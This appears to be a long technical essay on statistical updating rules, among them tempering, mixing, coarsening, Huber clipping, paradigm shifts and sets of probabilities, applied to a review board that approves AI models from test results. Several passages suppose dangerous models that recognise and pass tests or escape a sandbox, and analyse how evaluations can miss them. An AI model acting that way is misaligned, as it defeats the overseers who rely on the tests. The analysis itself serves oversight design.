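Tempering with a fixed exponent does not change what the posterior converges to. Bervoets and colleagues prove this by the same argument that supports Berk's theorem. The exponent multiplies every addition to the log odds by the same positive number, so the odds move in the same direction, but more slowly. This may help little with the dangerous model that passed 90 of 100 tests. With an exponent of 0.18, the board's probability of danger is 0.2% instead of 1 in 46 billion. The board still approves the model, and further tests of the same kind will make the board as certain as the Bayesian one.

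The argument assumes that the total weight of the evidence keeps growing. Mildner (2026), in *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces*, states this assumption explicitly in a much more general setting, which allows for dependent observations and covers both ordinary and tempered posteriors. His results hold if the number of observations times the exponent grows faster than the logarithm of the number of observations. The argument does not apply to the correlation discount, because its exponent shrinks fast enough as tests accumulate that the total weight never exceeds that of 1/r tests. Mildner also gives a counterexample to a 2009 theorem by Shalizi on how fast posteriors converge with dependent data, so parts of this theory were still being corrected in late 2026.

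Bervoets and colleagues study a different kind of slowness. Their observer computes the full Bayesian posterior after each observation but moves only part of the way towards it:

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian posterior

The weight γ shrinks as observations accumulate, for example as 1/n. It must shrink fast enough for random fluctuations to die out, but slowly enough that the observer never stops learning. Under these conditions, the observer's predictions converge to the weighted average of the hypotheses that has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. If one of the hypotheses is true, the observer finds it, as a Bayesian would.

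Their example has three possible results and three hypotheses. In truth, each result has probability 1/3. The hypotheses give the results these probabilities:

| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| Hypothesis B | 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| Hypothesis C | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |

All three hypotheses are wrong, and each diverges from the truth by about 0.049. An equal mixture of two of them reduces the divergence to about 0.009. An equal mixture of all three gives each result a probability of (1/5 + 2/5 + 2/5)/3 = 1/3, which is exactly right.

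A Bayesian cannot stay at that mixture. Each occurrence of result 1 halves the odds of A against B, and the other hypotheses lose odds in the same way when their own rare results occur. Suppose that 300 observations contain 90, 100 and 110 of the three results, which is ordinary random variation. A Bayesian who started from equal beliefs is now 99.9% sure of A, and later observations may make them just as sure of B.

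The slower observer also reacts to each result, but less and less. Starting from equal beliefs, a Bayesian who sees result 1 would lower the probability of A from 1/3 to 1/5. The slower observer, with γ = 0.01, lowers it only to 0.332. Results 2 and 3 raise it again, and at equal beliefs the three changes cancel on average. The observer eventually predicts perfectly without ever becoming sure of any hypothesis.

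This contrast shows why under-reaction isn't enough by itself. Tempering scales down the changes in the log odds, so confidence can still grow without limit. Mixing instead scales down the changes in the probabilities, and it keeps the observer near a compromise when no single hypothesis fits.

Mixing helps with the board's dangerous model, which passes 90% of tests. The best mixture of the 99% and 50% hypotheses puts a weight of about 18% on "dangerous", far above the board's 1% threshold, so the board holds the model. But mixing also blocks a safe model that passes 97% of tests because the graders make more mistakes than the board assumed. Bayesian updating correctly settles on "safe", while the mixing rule settles at a weight of about 4% on "dangerous", so the board never approves the model. In the long run, a board using the mixing rule with this threshold will hold every model with a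 pass rate below about 98.5%.

Bervoets and colleagues find the same trade-off in an example with two states and two signals. When the observer mistakes which signal indicates which state, a Bayesian becomes certain of the wrong state, while the mixing rule leaves a probability of 7/24 on the right one. When the observer matches signals to states correctly but overstates their strength, a Bayesian becomes certain of the right state, while the mixing rule leaves its probability at 17/24. In general, mixing brings beliefs about the state closer to the truth only when Bayes' rule does not lead to the truth.

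The 18% in the board's case is also a poor estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous, because it is the weight that makes two wrong hypotheses reproduce the observed pass rate. The mixing rule is more useful as a check on the tests, since the same paper suggests that beliefs that don't settle on one hypothesis are a sign of misspecification. The board could run the rule beside its ordinary calculation and investigate its tests if the results diverge. It should not rely on the rule to detect sudden changes, because at γ = 1/1,000 a failed test would raise a 0.1% probability of danger only to about 0.105%.

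### Small errors that change the answer

Berk's theorem describes the long run. Owhadi and colleagues ask how far a posterior can move, on the same data, if the description of the evidence changes slightly. They begin with a case where the posterior barely moves. A bag holds 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. Someone draws a coin and tosses it ten times, getting heads each time. The probability that it is the always-heads coin is then about 91%. Miscounting the coins by two, or overlooking that the supposedly fair ones land tails 51% of the time, hardly changes this probability.

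Their theorem gives a very different result for continuous measurements, such as a response time recorded to many decimal places. Closeness here means total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Under weak conditions, and if the measurements are fine enough, then for any chosen distance, however small, one model within that distance of the original gives a posterior estimate as high as the prior allowed, and another gives one as low as the prior allowed. Collecting more data does not remove this problem.

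In their example of the mechanism, two analysts estimate an unknown average between 0 and 1 before and after a single observation at one half. The first uses a family of smooth distributions and estimates about one half both times. The second uses nearly the same family, but cuts the probability of a tiny interval around one half by a factor of a billion in every distribution except those with an average close to 1. The second analyst also estimates about one half before the observation, but afterwards concludes that the average is close to 1, because only the unaltered distributions made the observation at all likely.

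Owhadi and colleagues respond to the objection that nobody would write down the second model without knowing the data. They answer that any worst-case analysis over a set of priors depends on the data in this way. They also show that limiting how strange a model may look gives less protection than one would expect. In one example, the highest prior estimate of a quantity is 50%. If the analyst knows the probability of each observation only to within a factor of 1.1, these small errors multiply across observations, and the highest possible posterior estimate rises to 87% after ten observations and above 99.9% after fifty.

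A more serious objection is that the instability depends on how closeness is measured. Two models can be close in total variation even if the probabilities they assign to one rare event differ by a factor of a billion, and any precise observation is a rare event. Bayesian updating depends on ratios, so it is unsurprising that it is unstable under a measure that ignores them. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) instead measures changes in the logarithm of the likelihood, and finds that small changes move the posterior by a proportionate amount. Owhadi and Scovel themselves report in *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference* (2014) that small changes to the prior, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, do not cause this instability in the large-data limit.

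Although the objection weakens the most dramatic conclusion, an overseer should still be most suspicious of the description of the tests when the posterior is most concentrated. Cvetković and Lie (2025), in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, prove that a posterior generally becomes more sensitive to errors in the likelihood or the prior as it concentrates.

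The board's pass-or-fail tests have finitely many outcomes, so the brittleness theorem does not apply to them. But its confident posterior depends heavily on the very small probability, 1/1,024, that a dangerous model passes all ten tests. If just 10% of dangerous models can pass every test, perhaps because they recognise the tests, the posterior rises from 0.011% to 1.1% and the board should hold, even if the other 90% behave as the board assumed.

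### Coarsened posteriors

*Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015) offers a way to reduce this sensitivity that is still Bayesian in form. Ordinary updating uses the probability of the exact data under each hypothesis, while a coarsened posterior uses the probability that data from the hypothesis would be close to the observed data. The analyst chooses a measure of distance and a rough tolerance, and small departures in that distance then change the posterior only slightly.

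When relative entropy (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures the distance, the coarsened posterior is approximately a tempered one with an exponent of 1/(1 + n/α), where α sets the tolerance. A sample of n observations then counts as n/(1 + n/α) observations, so the total weight of the evidence never exceeds α, whereas with a fixed exponent it would keep growing with n.

Miller and Dunson illustrate the method with a test of whether a coin is fair. Recording errors make a fair coin appear to land heads 51% of the time. Given enough tosses, the ordinary posterior probability that the coin is unfair approaches 1. They allow for errors of about 2 percentage points, which gives α = 1/(2 × 0.02²) = 1,250, and the coarsened posterior continues to favour a fair coin. When the apparent rate is 56%, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened posterior correctly favours an unfair coin. In a harder example,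 the data form two groups whose shapes differ from the bell curves the analyst assumes. Ordinary updating keeps adding groups as data accumulate, while the coarsened posterior settles on two.

The correlation discount has almost the same formula as coarsening. With r = 0.5, the ten tests count as 1.8, which corresponds to α = 2.2. By the coin example's rule, this α implies a tolerance of nearly 50 percentage points, the whole difference between the board's two hypotheses. A tolerance of 10 points gives α = 50, counts the ten tests as 8.3 and leaves a 0.034% probability of danger, so the board still approves. Coarsening is a good remedy for small errors in large samples. The board has only ten tests and a large error, and it would need to suspect that error already to choose a tolerance wide enough to cover it.

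### Modelling the dependence instead

Miller and Dunson concede that an analyst who can easily model how the data depart from the ideal should do so. The table compares the slower rules with that option under the board's original assumptions, with no grading mistakes. The last two rows use the populations described earlier, both with a correlation of 0.5.

| Method | Probability of danger after ten passes | Clean passes needed to approve |
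|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, independent tests | 0.011% | 4 |
| Coarsening with a 10-point tolerance | 0.034% | 4 |
| Fixed exponent of 0.18 | 3.1% | 20 |
| Correlation discount with r = 0.5 | 3.1% | No number is enough |
| Mixing with γ = 1/n | 1.9% | 37 |
| Bayes' rule, half of dangerous models treat the suite as one test | 2.7% | No number is enough |
| Bayes' rule, pass rates of dangerous models vary widely | 1.9% | 39 |

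Mixing gives nearly the same figures as the model with varying pass rates because in both, each further pass counts for less than the last. When pass rates vary in the assumed way, a dangerous model that has passed many tests is probably one that passes most tests, so another pass is weaker evidence of safety. The likelihood ratio of the nth pass is then 1 − 1/(2n), and mixing with γ = 1/n shrinks a small probability of danger by almost the same factor. A board that adopts the mixing rule for clean passes is therefore acting as if it believed that dangerous models' pass rates vary in this way. It would do better to write that assumption down so that it can check it.

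The board can do this check without a correlation or an exponent. If safe models pass every test, the likelihood ratio of ten passes is the share of dangerous models that pass all ten. The board can estimate this share by running the full suite on reference models known to be dangerous, as Kaur recommends for individual detection rates. It can approve if the share is below 1 in 11. If the reference models are a fair sample, the board needs at least 32 that each fail some test to be 95% confident that the share is that low. Few boards will have that many, and models trained to be dangerous may pass less often than models that became dangerous by accident.

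A board without such reference models has to guess the share, and using a slower rule is one way to do that. The correlation discount is a better guess than a fixed exponent because it limits how much repeated passes on similar tests can count. With the fixed exponent of 0.18, a developer could get the model approved by running ten more wordings of the same test. Under the discount, the model would have to pass a different kind of test, one that dangerous models able to pass the existing suite would probably fail.

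## How much weight should one surprising result carry?

Slower updating discounts all the evidence, but a board may worry only that a few results are wrong because a grader misread a transcript or the test software crashed. The board's original description doesn't allow for such errors, because under it a single failure proves danger.

### A cap and a floor

An ordinary likelihood ratio test multiplies the ratios of all the results, so a single ratio that is extremely large or close to zero can decide the outcome. The statistician Peter Huber wanted a test in which a few bad observations could never override the majority. His *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (1965) uses a clipped likelihood ratio, which replaces any ratio above a fixed cap with the cap and any ratio below a fixed floor with the floor.

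The cap and the floor come from his contamination model. If p is the distribution of results that a hypothesis predicts, Huber allows the true distribution to be any

p′ = (1 − ε)p + εh

where ε is a small share of the results and h can be any distribution at all. With ε = 2%, the board trusts its description for 98% of results and assumes nothing about the rest.

Suppose a dangerous model fails each test half the time and a safe one fails once in a thousand. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 500 and raises a 10% prior probability that the model is dangerous to 98%. Now suppose 2% of results are contaminated in the way that makes the two kinds of model hardest to tell apart. Every contaminated result is then a failure if the model is safe and a pass if it is dangerous, so the safe model's failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 2.1% and the dangerous model's falls from 50% to 49%. The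 likelihood ratio drops to about 23, and a failure raises the 10% prior to only 72%.

Statisticians call this hardest pair least favourable, like the prior in the urn example. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) explains that, for contamination of a given size, a likelihood ratio test between the two least favourable distributions errs most often when those distributions are the true ones. The best test for that pair therefore has the lowest worst-case error rate, which makes it the minimax test. With no contamination, the cap and floor disappear and the test becomes the ordinary likelihood ratio test, as *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) notes.

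With pass-or-fail tests, clipping gives exactly the posterior of a Bayesian who believes that safe models fail 2.1% of tests and dangerous ones 49%. A board that knows how often its tests break can enter those failure rates directly and doesn't need clipping. Bayesians have similar remedies for measurements on a scale. In *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, O'Hagan and Pericchi review models that treat extreme readings as less improbable than a bell curve would, so that a source that conflicts sharply with the others ends up being disregarded. They add that the formal results do not yet cover models as complex as those in routine use. Clipping is most useful to a board that can put a limit on the share of faulty results but cannot describe them.

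### Alarms lose more than reassurances

The same 2% hardly changes the weight of a pass. It moves the likelihood ratio from 0.50 to 0.52, so a single pass lowers the 10% prior to 5.5% instead of 5.3%. Clipping reduces the number of passes needed to cancel one failure from nine to five.

Clipping can change a decision. Suppose the model passes nine of its ten tests and fails one. The ordinary calculation gives a 9.9% probability that the model is dangerous, so the board holds it. The clipped calculation gives 0.7%, so the board approves it. After ten tests, a board using the ordinary calculation approves only models with no failures, while a board using the clipped calculation also approves those with one. The table shows how often each board would approve four kinds of model.

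| Model under test | Ordinary ratio: chance of approval | Clipped ratio: chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, and the tests work as described | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| Safe, but 2% of results are false failures | 81% | 98% |
| Dangerous, fails half of the tests | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Dangerous, fails one test in ten | 35% | 74% |

Clipping prevents most of the false alarms in the second row, but it has a drawback in the last row. When a dangerous model fails less often than the board expects, an occasional failure reveals the danger, and a board that uses clipping attributes that failure to a broken test.

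A rule can therefore be robust to bad data without being safe. Huber's rule treats the two hypotheses symmetrically. The lopsided effect comes from the board's tests, where a failure is strong evidence and a pass is weak evidence. If safe models passed half the time and dangerous ones once in a thousand, the clip would weaken passes instead. But oversight often resembles the board's case, because a safe model rarely does anything flagrant.

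The most flagrant results lose the most evidential weight. Suppose graders distinguish minor violations from severe ones, and dangerous models commit each kind in 25% of tests, while safe models commit a minor one in 5% and a severe one in 0.05%. The likelihood ratios are then 5 for a minor violation and 500 for a severe one. With 2% contamination, the minor violation keeps its ratio of 5, but the severe one falls to 12. A board should ask whether it wants this before it adopts the rule. A severe violation with a full log of the model's actions is harder to blame on the grader than a minor one, and the contamination model ignores that difference.

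An alarm that clipping has weakened may still be strong enough to act on. The board's threshold is 1%, so a 72% probability of danger leads to a hold, as 98% would. The margin is thinner for a model already in use that the board thinks is 0.1% likely to be dangerous. One failure raises this to 33% by the ordinary calculation and 2.3% by the clipped one, and both lead to a restriction. But if the board allows for 5% contamination, the cap drops to about 9, the probability reaches only 0.9%, and the model stays in use. For this model, any allowance above about 4.6% means that no single failure, however serious, can trigger a restriction. The board should calculate that limit before it chooses ε.

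The choice of ε can matter in other ways too. Vallinayagam and colleagues construct pairs of distributions, with only three possible results, for which slightly underestimating the contamination makes the test no better than guessing as data accumulate, because the probabilities of its two kinds of error come to add up to 1. Slightly overestimating it can greatly increase the number of results needed. They deliberately chose difficult pairs, and the board's two hypotheses are much further apart. With 2% contamination, the board still needs only four clean passes to approve a model. But if about a third of the results could be bad, the two contaminated descriptions would overlap, and no number of tests could tell them apart.

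The cap limits the weight of each result but not the total, so repeated failures can still add up to near certainty. For the same reason, the cap suits a monitor that checks after every result or watches for a sudden change, and *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) develops this use.

### When the failures keep coming

Clipping protects against a small share of bad results, but it does not help when the description is wrong about the ordinary ones. In the earlier example, a dangerous model passed 90 of 100 tests. With the failure rates used here, the ordinary calculation gives an 8.8% probability that the model is dangerous, which is enough for a hold, while the clipped calculation gives about 1 in 6 trillion. The model's 10% failure rate is far more than 2% contamination can explain in a safe model and far less than the board expects from a dangerous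 one, so Huber's guarantee no longer applies.

Huber remarked that the minority of observations that disagree with the rest might be a prime source of information for improving the theoretical model. Economists have studied an extreme version of this idea, in which agents respond to a surprise by replacing their beliefs.

Pietro Ortoleva, in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (2012), describes an agent with several candidate priors and a probability for each. The agent uses only the most probable prior. If that prior gave a piece of news a probability above some threshold, the agent updates the prior by Bayes' rule. Otherwise, the agent goes back to the full list, updates the probability of each candidate and adopts the one that is now most probable. Ortoleva's 2010 working paper gives the example of an investor whose economic model made a financial crisis very unlikely. After the crisis,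 she decides her model was wrong and picks another.

Suppose the board has two hypotheses about the model in use. Under the first, which the board considers 99% likely, training went well and the probability of danger is 0.1%. Under the second, training went badly and the probability of danger is 50%. The model then fails a test. The probability of this failure under the first hypothesis was 0.15%, which is below a threshold of, say, 1%, so the board returns to its list. The failure was far more likely under the second hypothesis, which now has a probability of 63%. The board adopts it, applies Bayes' rule and concludes that the model is 99.8% likely to be dangerous. The clipped calculation, which used only the first hypothesis, gave 2.3% on the same evidence.

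A Bayesian who gave weight to both candidates would arrive at 75%. Ortoleva's agent overshoots because it gives full weight to a candidate that is only 63% likely to be right. It also had no doubts before the failure, while the Bayesian already put the danger at 0.6%. Ortoleva intended the rule partly to describe how people overreact to dramatic news, and offers reasons why someone might follow it, such as the effort of working out every candidate's predictions. Experiments in *Weighting Models* (Aina and Schneider, 2025) suggest that people do think like this, since the most common way of updating gave full weight to whichever model best fitted the data.

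The rule has two features that an overseer might want. First, it specifies what the agent should believe after an event that had zero probability under the current prior, where Bayes' rule is undefined. Second, crossing the threshold makes the agent reconsider its prior but does not force the agent to replace it. If the board had given the second candidate 0.1% instead of 1%, the first would still have ranked highest after the failure, and the board would have kept it. Almost any detailed record of a model's behaviour is improbable in advance, so improbability by itself is a poor reason to change one's mind. But the agent can adopt only a candidate that was already on the list, so the rule would not help a board that had never thought of a model escaping from its sandbox.

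Planning to replace a prior also exposes the board to a Dutch book, a set of bets that it would accept but that together lose money whatever happens. Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, shows that these sure losses are small if the board rarely replaces its prior.

### Switching on accumulated evidence

Cuimin Ba's *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) studies an agent who can switch from its current description to a rival one. The agent computes the Bayes factor, which is the probability of all the data so far under the rival divided by their probability under the current description. Each probability is averaged over whatever the description leaves uncertain, weighted by the starting prior. The agent switches if the factor exceeds a threshold greater than 1 and otherwise updates the current description by Bayes' rule.

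Suppose the clipped board keeps its least favourable failure rates of 2.1% and 49%, and considers a rival description in which dangerous models fail only 10% of tests. Both descriptions start with a 10% probability of danger, and the board switches to the rival at a Bayes factor of 20. If one test in every ten fails, the Bayes factor in favour of the rival is about 15 after 60 tests and 32 after 70. The board then switches, and its probability of danger rises from almost zero to 97%.

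That is late, because if the board had given the two descriptions equal weight from the start, ordinary Bayesian updating would have put the probability of danger at 11% after the first ten tests, and the board would have held the model. Ba justifies the threshold by the physical or mental effort of changing one's whole approach. A review board may likewise have to rewrite its tests and procedures to adopt a new description, but it can hold a model while it decides whether to do so.

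Averaging over the uncertain parts of each description protects the board from rivals flexible enough to fit any result. In the online appendix to *Robust Misspecified Models* (2025), Ba considers an agent who instead judges each description by the version of it that fits the results best in hindsight. If the rival is flexible enough, this agent will eventually abandon even a correct description, however high the threshold for switching. A board should therefore ask critics to write down their alternative before they see the results.

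Wrong descriptions can also last forever under Ba's rule, even when the agent compares them with the correct one, because the agent's choices determine what evidence comes in. In Ba's example, extremely pessimistic investors stay out of the stock market and see nothing that contradicts them, while extremely optimistic investors trade and gradually learn the truth. Likewise, a board that wrongly believes a model is dangerous and never lets it run will not collect the deployment records that could change its mind. A board that wrongly believes the model is safe will collect them, but it may discover its mistake through an accident. A good record can also make an overseer complacent. In Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (2025), an agent worries less about having a wrong description while that description keeps explaining what happens.

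### Suspecting the result or the description

Huber's rule treats a surprise as a probable error in the data, while Ortoleva's treats it as a probable error in the beliefs. Which is more likely depends on how often each kind of error would produce such a surprise. Suppose that the model in use again has a 0.1% probability of being dangerous, and that the test harness (the software that runs and grades the tests) is broken 2% of the time and marks everything as a failure when it is. After one failure, there is a 93% chance that the model is safe and the harness is broken, a 5% chance that a safe model failed a working test, and a 2.4% chance that the model is dangerous. The board should doubt the result, but because 2.4% is above the board's threshold, it should restrict the model while it investigates the cause.

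The obvious next step is to run the test again. How to interpret the second result depends on whether the same fault could affect both runs.

| Second check | Probability of danger if it fails | Probability of danger if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same harness | 1.3% | 20% |
| Same model, independent harness | 37% | 1.2% |
| Known safe model, same harness | 0.1% | 33% |

On the same harness, a second failure makes danger less likely, because a broken harness produces a failure every time, while a dangerous model fails only half the time. A pass makes danger more likely, because it shows that the harness works and that the first failure was probably genuine. A board that reran the test and was reassured by a pass would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

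If the second run uses an independent harness, its result can be read in the ordinary way, with a failure pointing to danger and a pass to safety. An independent harness needs its own software and its own grader, and preferably a different scenario that tests the same behaviour. A safe model would fail on two such harnesses only about once in 2,300 cases, but the board's initial probability of danger was so low that two broken harnesses are still the most likely explanation, at 57%. A third independent failure would raise the probability of danger to 93%. If the second run is a pass, the probability of danger is still slightly above the threshold, and one more independent pass lowers it to 0.6%.

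The last row is the counterpart of Kaur's positive control. Running a known safe model on the suspect harness tests the harness directly and leaves the original failure to be judged on its merits. Repeating this over many tests also measures how often safe models fail, which shows whether an allowance of 2% was reasonable. If known safe models rarely fail and the model under review keeps failing one test in ten on independent harnesses, the results are sound and the board's description of dangerous models needs replacing.

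## What happens when the overseer keeps a range of probabilities?

Every rule so far produces a single probability that the system is dangerous. A board that doesn't know how often dangerous models pass its tests may feel that it can't justify a single number. It can instead keep a set of all the probability distributions it is unwilling to rule out. The lowest and highest probabilities of danger in the set are called the lower and upper probabilities.

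Suppose the board keeps its 10% prior and still believes that safe models pass every test, but will say only that dangerous models pass each test between 50% and 90% of the time. The standard way to update a set of probabilities is to apply Bayes' rule to each member separately, which the statistician Peter Walley called the generalized Bayes rule. After ten passes, the board's range for the probability of danger runs from 0.011% (assuming a 50% pass rate) to 3.7% (assuming 90%).

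The board's 1% threshold lies inside that range, so the board needs a further rule to reach a decision. The usual choice is the minimax rule, which, as in the urn example, may pick an action by drawing lots. With losses of 1 for a false alarm and 99 for a miss, a board that holds with probability h expects to lose

99p(1 − h) + (1 − p)h

if the probability of danger is p. At h = 99% this equals 0.99 whatever p is. A lower h does worse at the top of the range and a higher h does worse at the bottom, so the minimax board holds with probability 99%. It does the same for any range with 1% strictly inside it, whether the range is 0.9% to 1.1% or 0% to 100%.

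### Evidence that only widens the range

Ten passes replaced an exact 10% with a range, but every probability of danger in that range was lower than before. Some evidence widens the range without shifting it up or down. Grünwald and Halpern (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, repeat an example of Walley's. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. For example, the two tosses might always match or always differ. Before the first toss, the probability that the second lands heads is one half. If the first lands heads, the second is certain to land heads if the tosses always match and tails if they always differ, so the probability of heads now ranges from 0 to 1. The range is the same if the first lands tails.

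Statisticians call it dilation when a range of probabilities widens whatever the new observation is. The arithmetic is correct. The range widens because the observer knew the overall frequency of heads but not how the tosses were related, and after the first toss the answer depends entirely on that relation. Grünwald and Halpern accept that dilation can be quite reasonable, but problems arise when someone uses the dilated range to make a minimax decision.

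### Ignoring a signal that nobody can interpret

Suppose audits have established that 0.1% of the AI agents a company runs are dangerous. The company buys a new detector that shows red or green for each agent, but nobody knows how the colours relate to danger. Before looking at the detector, the overseer expects to lose 0.001 × 99 = 0.099 units by approving an agent and 0.999 units by holding it, so it approves.

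The detector then shows red. The overseer's set includes one distribution in which the detector shows red for exactly the dangerous agents, and another in which it shows red only for safe ones. The probability that the agent is dangerous therefore ranges from 0 to 1, and the minimax overseer holds with probability 99%. Green would have led to the same range and the same decision.

In 2004, Grünwald and Halpern proved in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that if an overseer knows only the base rate of danger, and nothing about how the detector's observation relates to danger, then ignoring the detector and taking the best action for the base rate is minimax optimal among all possible plans. They compare this to a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis and learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but a doctor who doesn't know which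 ones would sensibly ignore the address.

Approving every agent has an expected loss of 0.099 under every distribution in the set, because the distributions all share the same base rate of danger. The set includes a distribution in which colour and danger are independent, and under that distribution no plan has an expected loss below 0.099. So no plan has a lower worst-case expected loss than approving every agent. The table gives the expected loss per agent for three plans under three of the distributions.

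| What the colours mean | Approve every agent | Hold on red, approve on green | Hold with probability 99% on either colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and half of all agents show red | 0.099 | 0.549 | 0.99 |
| Red means dangerous, green means safe | 0.099 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Red means safe, green means dangerous | 0.099 | 1.098 | 0.99 |

The last column shows what the overseer does if it updates its set and then applies the minimax rule. Under every distribution in the set, it loses ten times as much as it would by ignoring the detector, so the policy is hard to defend as caution.

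Dilation can even make the overseer less cautious. If 10% of agents were dangerous, the overseer would hold every agent before seeing the colour, at an expected loss of 0.9. Seeing either colour, which it cannot interpret, would lead it to approve one agent in a hundred, at an expected loss of 0.99.

The theorem depends on three assumptions: the overseer has no probabilities for the different ways colour and danger might be related, it cannot rule any of them out, and the losses are the same for every colour. The last assumption would fail if, for instance, red meant that the agent could make bank transfers, because a miss would then do more harm.

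The second assumption can be weakened considerably. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) shows that ignoring the observation remains minimax optimal as long as the set contains, for each base rate it allows, a distribution in which the observation and the danger are independent. So before the colour can improve the minimax decision, the overseer has to rule out that colour and danger are independent. Being sure that red is never *less* likely from a dangerous agent than from a safe one isn't enough. If the overseer could establish that red is at least 11 times as likely from a dangerous agent, every member of the set would put the probability of danger above 1% after red and at or below 0.1% after green. The overseer could then hold on red and approve on green without a minimax rule. Finding out what the colours mean is worth at most 0.099 units per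 agent, which is the whole loss from ignoring them.

Instead of keeping a set of probabilities, an overseer could put a uniform prior over the possible relations between the observation and the outcome. Before seeing any past cases, this Bayesian also ignores the observation. After a few cases, it may start to see patterns in noise. In one of Grünwald and Halpern's examples from 2004, the two outcomes are equally likely, the observation is irrelevant, and one error is 1.4 times as bad as the other. After four past cases, the Bayesian's expected loss is more than 10% higher than that of someone who ignores the observation. But if the observation reveals the outcome perfectly, the same four cases are enough for the Bayesian to predict correctly, while someone who ignores the observation is wrong half the time. Ignoring a new signal is therefore best as a temporary policy, until someone has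 collected cases with known outcomes.

### When does the adversary choose?

Before looking, the overseer planned to approve on either colour, but after looking it holds on either colour. This is time inconsistency, in which the best plan before an observation differs from the best action after it. It can't happen to an overseer with a single probability distribution that it updates by Bayes' rule.

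In their later papers, Grünwald and Halpern describe two games against an imaginary bookie who wants the overseer to lose. In the first, the bookie chooses a distribution from the set, the detector shows a colour, and the overseer acts. In the second, the detector shows the colour before the bookie chooses. The best strategy in the first game is the plan that is minimax optimal before the observation. In the second, it is to update every distribution in the set and then apply the minimax rule.

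The base rate constrains the bookie much more in the first game. If the bookie makes red mean certain danger, no more than 0.1% of agents can show red, and green then means near-certain safety. In the second game, the bookie can make whichever color the detector shows mean danger. An overseer who updates its set and then plans for the worst prepares for danger on either color, as if every agent might be dangerous, although the audits found that 999 in 1,000 are safe.

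Each strategy is consistent within its own game, so the apparent change of mind comes from switching games halfway. Few overseers face a real bookie, as Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge, but the comparison still helps an overseer decide which calculation to use. How a detector's colours relate to danger is normally a fixed fact that the overseer doesn't know, so the first game is the better description. The second would fit if someone could still change what the colour means after seeing it.

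The two calculations agree if the set is rectangular, a condition that the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider developed in 2003. A set is rectangular if combining the probability of each colour from one member, the probability of danger after red from a second and the probability of danger after green from a third always gives a member of the set. For example, the set is rectangular if the overseer gives separate ranges for the share of agents that show red, the danger after red and the danger after green, and allows every combination. Updating every member is then minimax optimal from the start. If every member also gives every observation a positive probability, the best plans before and after the observation are exactly the same.

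The set with the known base rate isn't rectangular, because the base rate constrains the two colours jointly. The overseer could make it rectangular by adding the missing combinations, but the enlarged set would contain every possible distribution, including those in which all agents are dangerous. The overseer would then plan from the beginning to hold 99% of agents, and would be consistent only because it had discarded the information from the audits.

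### Does the range match the frequencies?

An overseer who reports a range should also want it to be calibrated. Grünwald and Halpern extend calibration to sets of probabilities by grouping together the observations after which the overseer reports the same range. An updating rule is calibrated if updating the set of probabilities on that whole group, instead of on the single observation, gives the same range.

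By this standard, updating every probability in the range fails in the detector example. The overseer reports "0% to 100%" after both red and green, so all agents fall into the same group, and exactly 0.1% of them are dangerous. The reported range is far wider than the overseer's knowledge supports. An overseer that ignores the colour reports 0.1% each time, which is correct for the group. It also correctly expects to lose an average of 0.099 units per agent.

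A calibrated rule can still report needlessly wide ranges. Grünwald and Halpern therefore look for rules that are sharply calibrated, meaning that no other calibrated rule gives narrower ranges. They prove that if the set is convex (it contains every mixture of its members), such a rule always exists, and it always works by sorting the possible observations into groups and updating only on which group the observation falls into. Ignoring the observation puts everything in one group, while the generalized Bayes rule gives each observation its own group. If the set is both convex and rectangular, the generalized Bayes rule is itself sharply calibrated. Similarly, an overseer with a well-understood test and a poorly understood detector might group agents by their test results and ignore the colours.

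Grouping doesn't always give the minimax plan. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car, and the host opens another door to reveal a goat. The contestant doesn't know how the host chooses when both remaining doors hide goats. If switching has a small cost, the minimax plan is still always to switch. The host's two possible actions can be grouped in only two ways, and neither gives this plan. Putting them in one group means ignoring the host's action, which leads the contestant to stay. Keeping them separate means updating every member of the set, which leads the contestant to switch only about half the time.

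### Paying not to know

An overseer that updates every member of its set and foresees the result has a reason to avoid the detector. Its worst-case expected loss is 0.099 if it decides without looking and 0.99 if it looks, so it would accept up to 0.891 units of additional loss to keep the detector switched off. Grünwald and Halpern credit the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld with noticing this willingness to accept a loss to avoid information. Good's theorem about free evidence does not rule out this behavior because the theorem assumes a single prior.

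In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) regard such behaviour as a reason to reject this whole way of making decisions. Their main example is an urn with 120 balls, 40 of them black and the rest red or yellow in an unknown ratio. Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that a reasonable person might prefer betting on black to betting on red, but prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". No single probability distribution fits both preferences. The minimax rule does, because black wins a third of the time while red might never win, and "red or yellow" wins two thirds of the time while "black or yellow" might win only a third.

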